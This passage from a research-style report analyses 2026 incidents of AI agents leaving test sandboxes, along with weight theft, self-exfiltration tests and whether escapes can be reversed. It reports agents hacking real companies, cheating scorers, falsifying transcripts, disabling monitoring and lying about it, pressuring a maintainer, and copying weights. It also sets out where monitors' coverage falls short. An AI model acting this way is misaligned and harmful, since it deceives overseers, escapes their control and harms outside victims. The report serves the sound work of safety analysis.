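Many of the agents that went looking had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of those agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

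Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without doing it. They could have submitted these answers and passed, because OpenAI did not use a scorer that read transcripts and rejected answers obtained by cheating. However, the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that it did. Hundreds of them attacked a real company, mainly to learn how to fool the scorer they expected.

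The agents organised themselves surprisingly well. The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible. It passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. That second agent then handed out about a tenth of the work assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. The agents realised that the attack was out of bounds and unethical, but expected it to help the others cheat.

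Agents also tampered with records, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. This happened in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those examined. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, and the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. Even so, a developer can't rely on a log if the agent can change what goes into it.

OpenAI did not stop the attack. A large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because an unrelated process ended them, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

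The investigation was limited to seven questions agreed with OpenAI, and nearly all its data came from 7 to 13 July. The investigators could not run the research model themselves. There was too much text for them to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, although copies of it had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published findings, but the investigators, who took no payment, state that they disclosed any important removals.

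The figures of 1,200 and 700 are probably about right, because the message board survived and the investigators could trace messages to the agents that wrote them. But the inquiry did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the account of the missed warnings is OpenAI's own. That account is more believable because it is unflattering, but nobody independent has checked whether staff missed other warnings.

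### What came out later

In September outside researchers found that OpenAI agents with web access for research tasks had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis. Some of the same researchers then reported that in May OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public software library. Willison's running list of such incidents includes the Wikimedia Foundation's October finding that OpenAI agents had edited its wikis, tried unsuccessfully to exploit a note-taking tool and sent hundreds of thousands of data queries.

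Another OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

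Outsiders revealed the wiki and RubyGems cases, which suggests that the technical account of the Hugging Face attack covered only part of what OpenAI's agents did that spring. Accounts from companies whose agents have left fewer public traces may have similar gaps.

### An open connection at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have got internet access. Anthropic found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude broke into the systems of a real organisation. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic found all three within a day of starting the review.

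All three incidents happened in tests set up with Irregular, an outside company that builds hacking exercises. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, and neither had properly checked. Claude therefore did not have to defeat a barrier to leave the test environments. It then got into real systems by basic means, such as weak passwords.

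The three models involved reacted differently:

- In four runs Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website had the same name as the fictional target. It took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In every run it eventually recognised that the company was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Early on, the model had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
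- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. When it worked out that the target was real, it stopped.

Two of the three victims had not noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. A developer therefore can't rely on victims to report attacks by its agents.

### The same testing company at other developers

Irregular had also run tests for OpenAI, Meta and Google. On 29 July it told OpenAI that a misconfiguration had let models in one of its exercises reach the internet, though these models too had been told they had no access. Willison quotes OpenAI as saying that the fictional target again shared its name with a real website, which the model exploited.

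Meta disclosed its case on 5 August. An error by its testing partner had given a model internet access, and the model hacked another company, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). Fortune (2026) identifies the partner as Irregular. A source cited in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* said the model, Muse Spark 1.1, also changed the victim's internal systems. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter questioning Meta's sandbox, its real-time monitoring and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards.

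Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, again in a test by Irregular. It guessed passwords in one case and used publicly available ones it had found in the other two. Google said the model ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real. Google had known about the break-ins since July but confirmed them only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked.

The four developers with this problem all used one supplier, and at least three of the four cases involved a connection that should have been closed. The cases are therefore closer to one repeated fault than to four independent failures. They are strong evidence that the developers did not check their supplier's work, but much weaker evidence about how often other test environments fail.

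The Next Web (2026) reports that the firm Frontier Security was testing the defensive skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot AI, in a sandbox with its outgoing connection left open. The model went online, downloaded the test's answers from GitHub and read them, but it did not hack anyone. Irregular was not involved in this case.

The two organisations best placed to explain the Kimi case disagree about it. Callahan reports that AISI blames the way Frontier Security configured AISI's test software. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, accepts that the sandbox leaked, but says in eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* that the model's decision to use the leak suggests it lacks internal guardrails. Both explanations could be correct, though each shifts responsibility away from the organisation offering it.

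### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models across two simulated networks. AISI deliberately left the internet connection open so that agents could download tools. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented online identities to pressure one of them. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

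The agents never tried to break out of AISI's sandbox. Their activity began on 25 July, and on 28 July a general security monitor detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran. Such a monitor could have caught the agents days earlier. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for weaker models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

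In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. That may have encouraged the agent to break them, but some agents also broke the rules when they had everything they needed to solve the task.

### Why the incident rates differ so much

Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. At AISI, 10 of 122 runs included unauthorised action, or about one in 12. The second rate is about 1,900 times the first, although both sets of tests included Mythos 5.

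The main difference is probably in what each organisation counted. Anthropic included every run in which Claude could have got online, but did not report how many had both a live connection and a task hard enough to make the model look elsewhere. If only 600 runs did, the rate among them would be 1%. Anthropic also counted only break-ins, while AISI's total includes failed attempts and misleading messages.

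The rate is also sensitive to small details because it is based on only six runs, four of which came from one exercise whose fictional company happened to share its name with a real one. If the name had been different, Anthropic might have found only two runs, or one in about 70,500. Anthropic later added a fourth incident, so the July count may have been too low.

AISI's rate would overstate how often everyday agents misbehave. Its agents had open internet access, no hacking filters and a difficult task, so they had far more opportunity and reason to misbehave than an agent that books meetings. The rate also varied greatly between models. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44 runs.

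A company therefore cannot use either figure to predict how often its own agents will escape. The figures are more useful for planning tests similar to those that produced them. At Anthropic's rate, a million similar runs would produce about 43 break-ins, so a developer testing on this scale should expect some unless it closes the connection.

### METR's 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases in which an agent knowingly acted against its user's intentions. Few are escapes, but the cases show how agents behave when they ignore a limit. METR scores each one for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid notice).

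Both scales have four tiers, based on the minimum oversight needed to catch or stop the agent, much as RAND defines a security level by the attacker it should stop. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Higher up, it gets around routine security or monitoring. In the top tier, it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down.

Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even if they had looked more closely. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had applied it. Some incidents came close to meeting the requirements for a minimal rogue deployment, in which agents run without their developer's authorisation or oversight.

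The collection can't show how common such behaviour is. METR chose 18 incidents from its own tests because they seemed interesting, out of more than 100 successful attempts at cheating. Another 21 come from documents that Anthropic published about its models, three come from an OpenAI blog post, and companies shared the last two anonymously. Anthropic's large share may reflect its openness more than its models' behaviour. Companies may also have missed worse incidents or kept quiet about them.

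METR's reassuring point about monitoring may already be out of date. Its listed sources account for all 44 cases, so the count appears to leave out the Hugging Face attack, in which agents falsified parts of their own transcripts. In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One of the agents then falsely denied having done so.

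The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* rates the 2026 incidents at Level 2 on a five-level loss-of-control scale that starts at 0.

### Defeated barriers, open doors and ignored alarms

Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, complains that people treat these incidents as the same although they involved different failures. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, he distinguishes OpenAI's agents, which found a way out of containment, from those that had a connection by accident or by design. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he says. The table applies his distinction to the main cases and shows what happened to any warnings.

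| Case | How the agents got out | Warnings and discovery |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Defeated a barrier | Staff saw signs around 26 May and on 27 June, and restarted tests on 7 July |
| Anthropic | Door open by mistake | No alarm; a review found the cases up to three months later |
| OpenAI, tested by Irregular | Door open by mistake | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July |
| Meta | Door open by mistake | Public disclosure on 5 August |
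| Google | Route unclear, in a test by Irregular | Google knew in July and confirmed the case in September |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Door open by mistake | The testing firm reported it |
| AISI | Door open on purpose | General alarm after about three days; staff stopped the tests within an hour |
| OpenAI agents on public wikis | Used permitted web access | Outside researchers found the messages months later |

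In most of the cases, agents got out through connections that had been left open, just as most prison escapes are walkaways. The one case in which agents clearly defeated a barrier involved far more of them and did the most damage. The frequency of open connections is a reason to check them, but the severity of the worst case is a reason to build a stronger sandbox as well. Checking connections is much cheaper, so developers have little excuse for not doing it.

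How long agents stay outside their test environment can depend on whether staff act on alarms. Anthropic had no alarm. AISI's alarm came late, but its staff responded almost immediately. OpenAI had the most warnings of the three and took the longest to act on them, probably because each one looked like an ordinary technical problem. Staff who saw hacking on the network on 27 June had an innocent explanation, because OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test.

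### Operational failure or misaligned models?

Anthropic considers its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that surrounds a model and connects it to its tools. On this reading, the models did what they were asked in an environment that people had set up wrongly. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute agrees. She told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She and Techdirt both object to the word "rogue".

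Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that studies scheming by AI models, takes the models' behaviour more seriously. Agents from several developers chose unauthorised routes when they looked useful. He thinks this is hard to fix because the companies have strong commercial reasons to train it out of their models and have not managed to.

Different models behaved differently in the same set-up, so the set-up cannot be the whole explanation. Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it knew was real, while Anthropic's newer research model and Google's Gemini stopped. In the AISI tests, Mythos 5 misbehaved far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. If both models were equally prone to misbehave, a gap at least that large against Mythos 5 would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that, because some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind, so their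 runs were not fully independent.

The models alone cannot explain the escapes either. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often its models tried to break into outside systems during ExploitGym. They did so less than 1% as often with the instructions and software of its public coding product as with the simpler research set-up. These early results come from a company with an interest in showing that its products are safe, but it would be hard to produce an effect that large by careful selection alone.

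Operational failure better explains the cases where a connection was left open. Closing it would have protected every victim, whichever model was being tested. Several of the models also had some reason to believe that their targets were fictional, because their developers had told them so. Opus 4.7 is the exception, because it continued after it had stopped believing this. Mythos 5's behaviour in AISI's tests is harder to judge, because AISI can't be certain when the model understood that it was acting in the real world.

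The misaligned-model reading fits the Hugging Face attack better. Those agents knew they were out of bounds, and they worked for days on ways to hide their cheating. OpenAI found that its training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing it broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a positive reward. Attempts to probe off-limits systems became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

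Later disclosures make it hard to accept OpenAI's description of the attack as misaligned behaviour in "an outlier scenario", a rare mix of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. In May, OpenAI's agents were leaving each other notes about missing files during ordinary training tasks unrelated to hacking. Impossible tasks also arise whenever someone loses a file or gives an agent the wrong permissions.

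The operational failures still determined how far the attack went, because staff could have stopped the test on 27 June regardless of why the models attacked. Which reading is correct matters more for deciding what level of containment future agents need. A modest sandbox with a tested connection is enough if models only use access that was left open, but if they look for weaknesses when a task gets hard, the sandbox has to withstand a skilled attack.

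Newer models may need less restraint. Anthropic ran tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often its models used passwords or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). That is a large improvement in a few months, but Mythos 5.2 often considers that it may be in a test, so it may behave differently in real work. Even at a rate of 3.1%, about 31 of every 1,000 agents in scenarios like these would reach outside the sandbox.

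## How model weights could leave, by theft or by the model's own act

The agents that left their test environments in 2026 took passwords, test answers and private code, but no published account describes one taking model weights. People have leaked or stolen weights at least three times, and in two of those cases the developer had already shared the model with outsiders.

### What has leaked so far

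The table lists the best-known losses of weights and other AI secrets.

| Case | Who had access | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | Outside hacker | Weights of an image model |
| Google, 2022–23 | Employee | Thousands of pages on chips and computing systems |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Outside hacker | Staff messages |
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Probably an approved researcher | Weights |
| Mistral, 2024 | A customer's employee | Compressed weights of an older model |
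| Anthropic, 2026 | Contractors | Use of a leading model, but no weights |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Employee, according to prosecutors | Possibly recordings of executives' meetings |

In February 2023 Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models. About a week later somebody posted them on the forum 4chan. In January 2024 a leaked model by the French company Mistral appeared on Hugging Face, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The leaked copy was compressed but still worked well, which supports RAND's advice to assume that a thief needs much less than the full file.

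Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took secrets about the machines that train AI models, but not the models themselves. He began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022, and Google first detected uploads about a year and a half later. According to prosecutors, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China, which made it look as if he was at work. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

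Contractors can be insiders too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a few people at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an access key. For about two weeks they could use Claude Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut off their access within 90 minutes. About 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's feedback systems, and their employers had vetted them instead of Anthropic. Anthropic admitted that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of these suppliers.

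AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that in October federal agents charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Prosecutors say he was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company, and that he used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. These are allegations, and nobody has accused him of taking weights.

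Five people told reporters that OpenAI staff had warned managers about weak security since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Anyone with access to the company's main code repository could see technical details of many unrelated projects. The repository was large and confusing, which may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it. OpenAI says it keeps the weights and its most sensitive work elsewhere, under strict access controls.

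Outsiders have also got into the messaging systems where staff discuss their work. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions a hacker who reportedly did this at OpenAI in 2023. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #192* that security testers reached Anthropic's Slack in October 2026 through flaws in other companies' products. These break-ins could expose research secrets even if the weights are well protected.

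People with legitimate access were probably responsible for five of the seven cases in the table. Their true share may be lower, because a company can identify its own employee more easily than a foreign hacker who leaves few traces.

As of early December 2026, no theft of a leading company's current weights is on the public record, but this is only weak evidence that none has happened. A thief leaves the original in place, so the company might never find out, and an intelligence agency that stole weights would keep quiet. If each theft had a one-in-five chance of becoming public, three thefts would still have about an even chance (0.8³, or 51%) of all staying secret.

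### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand on RAND's scale

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. An Israeli report on the story, *חשש בארה"ב* (ynet, 2026), says the companies can cope with routine attacks but remain exposed to advanced spying by states such as China. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (quoted in Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

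The rating is less certain than it sounds. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, the newspaper relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the story. Anthropic objected that RAND made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is fair because some of the tests required for SL3 need the company's cooperation.

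According to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic said that month that its ASL-3 measures are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that use previously unknown software flaws. It added that no leading developer could currently stop those attackers.

Anthropic listed ten controls on its weights, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people for access, and a fresh login every hour for powerful cloud accounts. The public version of the report withholds caveats about six of the ten and doesn't identify which six, so outsiders can't tell how well the controls work.

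Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder. It keeps adding computers at providers whose security varies, and models are improving faster than defences. Thieves will also have more reason to steal the weights as Anthropic closes easier ways to copy a model's abilities. One of these is to train a cheaper model on a better one's answers, which protecting the weights can't prevent. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10000 vulnerabilities are the same ones* reports that Anthropic traced 16 million exchanges of this kind to three Chinese developers.

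Both companies have started to spend more on security. In August OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its employees. Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there, and that it expected more to try.

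Rosen accepts that stronger protection could slow model development. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense. If he is right, a company is unlikely to reach SL4 alone. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies should be required to do much more.

### The insiders Anthropic left out of ASL-3

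On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing its first model under ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote to narrow the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covers. The amended version excludes every insider working for a state and all "sophisticated insiders".

The policy defined a sophisticated insider, regardless of skill, as anyone with standing access to the systems that process the weights or the ability to request temporary access. A basic insider had neither. The standard therefore covered a salesperson who tried to steal the weights, but not a researcher whose job involved using those systems.

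Anthropic gave no reason for the change in its public note, but an employee offered some in reply to Habryka in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. At that level of capability, the employee was mainly worried about lone terrorists and small groups, and thought it enough to keep out most opportunistic attackers. The employee also argued that it is hard to guard against people who need access to do their jobs, and that a rule would add little safety because the company already has its own reasons to keep this group small and well vetted.

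Critics thought the timing suggested that Anthropic could not meet its earlier standard. Habryka, who wrote the post for LessWrong, worried more about the companies that run the data centres. The policy promised protection against corporate spies, and a model's weights are only as safe as the provider that hosts them. If a provider's staff and executives counted as sophisticated insiders, the exclusion might cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, rather than the 50 to 100 that Habryka and others had assumed.

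The Anthropic employee replied that far fewer people at these providers had authorised access to the weights. The employee had taken "sophisticated" to mean people with that authorisation, and could not find out why the policy used broader wording. Another employee said that ASL-3 protections also applied in the cloud. Habryka thought a provider was unlikely to try to steal the weights, and put the chance of an attempt within a year at roughly 6%. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether Anthropic's promise was clear, and Habryka has the better case there because Anthropic's own staff were unsure what the definition meant.

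The LLaMA and Mistral leaks put weights on the open internet, where anybody could take them. An employee who believes that AI should be free for everyone could do the same, so the focus on terrorists is reasonable only if an insider would have to sell the weights to one.

Prison escapes also suggest that security standards should cover people who can already reach a model's weights. At Clinton, both employees who helped the prisoners had regular contact with them through their jobs, so a standard that excluded staff who could pass things to inmates would have missed both. The prisoners also needed months to prepare, while someone with access to a model's weights might need only a few hours.

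Limits on outgoing data and approval by two people also restrict employees with access, but Anthropic does not promise that these measures will stop the insiders it excludes. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, so a company that makes no such promise can hardly claim to have fully reached that level.

### The AI agent as an insider

An agent with standing access to the systems that process weights would be a sophisticated insider under the 2025 definition, so the standard would not cover it. This is no longer a remote possibility. By August 2026, Claude was writing a large majority of the code Anthropic added to its production systems, according to The Next Web.

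Anthropic described an incident that month in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start helper agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of the helpers deleted many other jobs. Anthropic did not log this employee's use of AI or monitor the agents, and it found out only because the jobs were gone.

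Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this without a record. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks. The incident was discovered because of the damage it caused, and an agent that had copied a file instead of deleting jobs would have left much less to notice.

Even where Anthropic monitors its agents, it checks only some of what they do. One of its monitors covers a quarter of the important actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. At the 0.2% rate, if requests are sampled independently, the monitor has an 18% chance of sampling at least one of an agent's 100 requests (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰) and an 86% chance of sampling at least one of 1,000. It is therefore likely to sample part of a long campaign but miss a single decisive step.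 It also reviews traffic afterwards, so it can't stop a theft in progress.

Human reviewers see about 50 suspicious cases a week. Earlier in 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. More complete monitoring would cost more, but Anthropic could start with the agents that work near its weights, since there are presumably far fewer of them.

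Agents can also make a human insider more dangerous. The engineer charged at OpenAI allegedly used the company's AI tool for his research. An employee once needed months to learn where a company kept its secrets, but can now ask an agent that has already read everything the employee is allowed to see. This makes it more important to limit what each employee can read.

### What tests of self-exfiltration have measured

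Self-exfiltration takes four steps: reaching the weights, getting them out, finding computers for the copy and keeping it running. Researchers have tested whether models can complete these steps and, separately, whether they attempt them.

In 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, ran some of the first tests of whether AI agents could survive and copy themselves. It gave agents built on the best models of the time 12 related tasks, such as setting up a language model on a new server, and the agents completed only the easiest tasks.

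In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that two freely available models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, could make working copies of themselves. One succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and the other in 9 of 10. But the researchers had told the models to copy themselves, and the weights were already on the computer the agents were using, so the models skipped the two steps that a developer's security is meant to prevent.

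AISI tested the steps separately in *RepliBench* (2025), which has 65 tasks in 20 groups. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50% in 15 of the groups, and in 9 when only the hardest versions of the tasks were counted. Models could rent computers and get weights out of simple security set-ups. They struggled to pass the identity checks that some cloud companies require and to set up copies that would keep running. By the end of 2025, AISI reported success rates of about 60% on its self-replication tests, up from 5% in 2023.

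A model's success rate on each step overstates how often it would complete the whole chain. With a 60% chance at each of four steps, a model would succeed about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). But a developer runs many agents, and if ten tried independently, there would be about a 75% chance that at least one succeeded. The real figure would probably be lower, because copies of one model often fail in the same way.

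Tests of whether models are willing to copy their own weights have found much lower rates. In December 2024, Apollo Research gave models a goal and access to files that appeared to be their own weights, and let them discover that the company planned to replace them. OpenAI's o1 tried to copy the files to another server in about 2% of cases.

When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the model occasionally tried to copy its weights out in extreme fictional situations, such as when it was about to be retrained for clearly harmful purposes. It was much more willing to continue an attempt that seemed to have already begun than to start one. This is worrying because, in 2026, OpenAI's agents found and used material that earlier agents had left behind. Agents that would never start an attempt themselves could therefore help with a rare one that another agent had begun.

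No model is publicly known to have copied its own weights out of a developer's systems in real use. This is somewhat more reassuring than the lack of known thefts, because an agent has no government helping it and its actions are usually logged. But OpenAI's agents got deep into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, so the early tests are a poor guide to how well current models could breach a developer's defences.

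The size of the weights may now be a bigger obstacle than the hacking, but it protects them only if the developer limits outgoing data. At one gigabit per second, a one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to send. OpenAI's staff took longer than that on 19 July to begin stopping their tests after an alert. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, sending the file would take 100 days. A runaway copy of a leading model would also need many specialised chips, which it would have to rent or steal.

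## Can an escape be reversed?

Frequent escapes can be acceptable at a security level if they end quickly and do little harm. Suppose ten people a year walk away from a prison camp, and police bring each of them back after a week. On average, about 0.2 of them are free at any time (10 × 7 ÷ 365). If nobody came back, 100 would be free after ten years. Because permanent escapes add up, they have to be extremely rare at any level where they can happen.

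### How often police recapture prisoners

Peterson's *Catch 'em if you can* (2024) covers 610 people who escaped from American prisons and jails. More than 91% were back in custody within a year. According to Sottile, 81.5% of those were back within a week, which is about 74% of all the escapees. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance reports more than 92% for 611 inmates, but the two studies probably used the same data, so they don't confirm each other. The pattern looks similar in Western Australia, where the state's Office of the Inspector of Custodial Services (2015) lists 70 escapes. Of these, 59 ended within a week, and only one prisoner never returned.

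Peterson said in the NPR interview carried by GPB that fugitives without outside help have to steal or find everything they need, and that every crime or contact makes capture more likely.

Peterson found that people who walked away from nonsecure facilities were less likely to be recaptured, and stayed out longer, than people who escaped from secure ones. The United States Sentencing Commission found that people sentenced for federal escapes, most of whom had left halfway houses, were at large for a median of one month. Of the 746 Georgia escapes with usable dates in WABE's *Hundreds Of Georgia Inmates Escape*, more than half ended within three days, but 27% lasted more than a few months.

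Peterson's explanation is that hardly anyone looks for a low-risk person with a few months left to serve. He found his cases by searching public sources, which probably missed many such people, so the 91% figure may be too high.

Prisons can tolerate walkaways partly because they recapture escapees and partly because most escapees do little harm while free. Peterson estimates that fewer than 5% use violence. An AI developer who wants to justify a loose containment level by comparing it with a prison camp would need to show that an escaped system is both easy to recover and unlikely to do much damage before it is recovered.

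### An agent that is still on the developer's machines

If an agent leaves its sandbox, its developer can stop it by shutting down the model. AISI did this in July 2026, when its staff stopped every test within an hour of an alarm.

Shutting down an agent doesn't retrieve data it has sent elsewhere or remove what it left on other systems. For example, the OpenAI agents of 19 July used material from earlier agents that were no longer running.

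Whether an escape can be reversed also depends on how quickly the developer can stop the AI. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that no rule can shorten the time a train's brakes need, but a speed limit can ensure that the train stops soon enough. OpenAI's staff took more than five hours to act on the alert of 19 July, and a developer that slow should limit what an agent can reach in that time. Unlike a train, an AI can work out how its stop mechanism works and try to defeat it.

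The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer has proposed using that ability as a safety mechanism. An AI's main goal would be to shut itself down, but its containment would prevent it from doing so. A weak system would do useful work, its secondary goal, while one strong enough to defeat its containment would shut itself down. *The Law of Stop* objects that the scheme works only if developers then stop building stronger AI, which no engineer can guarantee.

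### Stolen weights

Nobody can be sure of recovering stolen weights, because the thief can make unlimited copies and could return one while keeping others. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, calls verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. Even an honest developer would struggle to prove that it had deleted a model, because training spreads many copies across different chips and saves more along the way. If a small group had the weights, the authorities might stop the weights from spreading further, but checking that nobody had made another copy would be extremely difficult.

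Barnett rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few, so investigators could not find a stolen copy just by watching the largest data centres. Barnett's wider aim of keeping open the option to restrain AI development is controversial, but the difficulty of deleting every copy of a model is much harder to dispute, because it applies to any digital file.

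The thief's advantage may shrink over time, though. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, a model that costs $90 million to train today would cost about $10 million in two years if the price of computing stayed the same. By then, many others could build something similar. Part of the harm from a theft would therefore be that defenders lose time they could have used to fix software flaws or prepare for new weapons. The shrinking advantage would offer little protection if the thief used the model in the first month.

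### A model that copies itself out

A model that copied itself could multiply as easily as stolen weights, but without a human accomplice it would have to get chips, electricity and money on its own. If a copy needs 16 chips and each rents for $3 an hour, it costs about $1,150 a day to run. The model would have to earn or steal that much without attracting the attention of banks, cloud providers or the police. A foreign government that stole the weights could run them in its own data centre.

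According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), such a model could keep going only if new copies appear faster than defenders take old ones down. Suppose 100 copies are running, and each day their number grows by 10% before defenders remove a fifth of them. After 30 days, about two are left (100 × 0.88³⁰). If the daily growth is 30% instead, there are more than 300 (100 × 1.04³⁰). Anything that makes hardware harder to get, such as identity checks on people who rent it, could therefore decide the outcome.

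Defenders could win this race and still fail to remove the last copies. Gruetzemacher warns that an AI might leave dormant copies on scattered devices, which would need no chips or money until they restarted. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) points out that copies on many people's machines cannot all be switched off from one place. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that no one would have the authority to enforce a shutdown across all the organisations involved.

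### One prisoner, many copies

A single arrest ends a prisoner's escape, but an escaped model may have many copies. Suppose investigators have a 91% chance of finding any given copy, the same as the recapture rate for prisoners. If ten copies are hidden independently, the chance of finding them all is 39% (0.91¹⁰). With 50 copies, it is less than 1%. In practice, one clue, such as a shared payment account, might expose many copies at once, but any copy investigators miss can be used to make more.

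Developers also have advantages that prisons lack. They can pause an agent mid-task, inspect its records, and retrain it or restore an earlier version. After a theft, they can study the original to learn how the stolen copy is likely to behave, and tell the people looking for it what they find.

But retraining the original does nothing to a copy on someone else's computer, and a thief can retrain that copy too. The comparison with a prison camp works reasonably well for an agent that its developer can shut down before it can do much harm, but it doesn't work for stolen weights.

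### Could a company stop a rogue deployment today?

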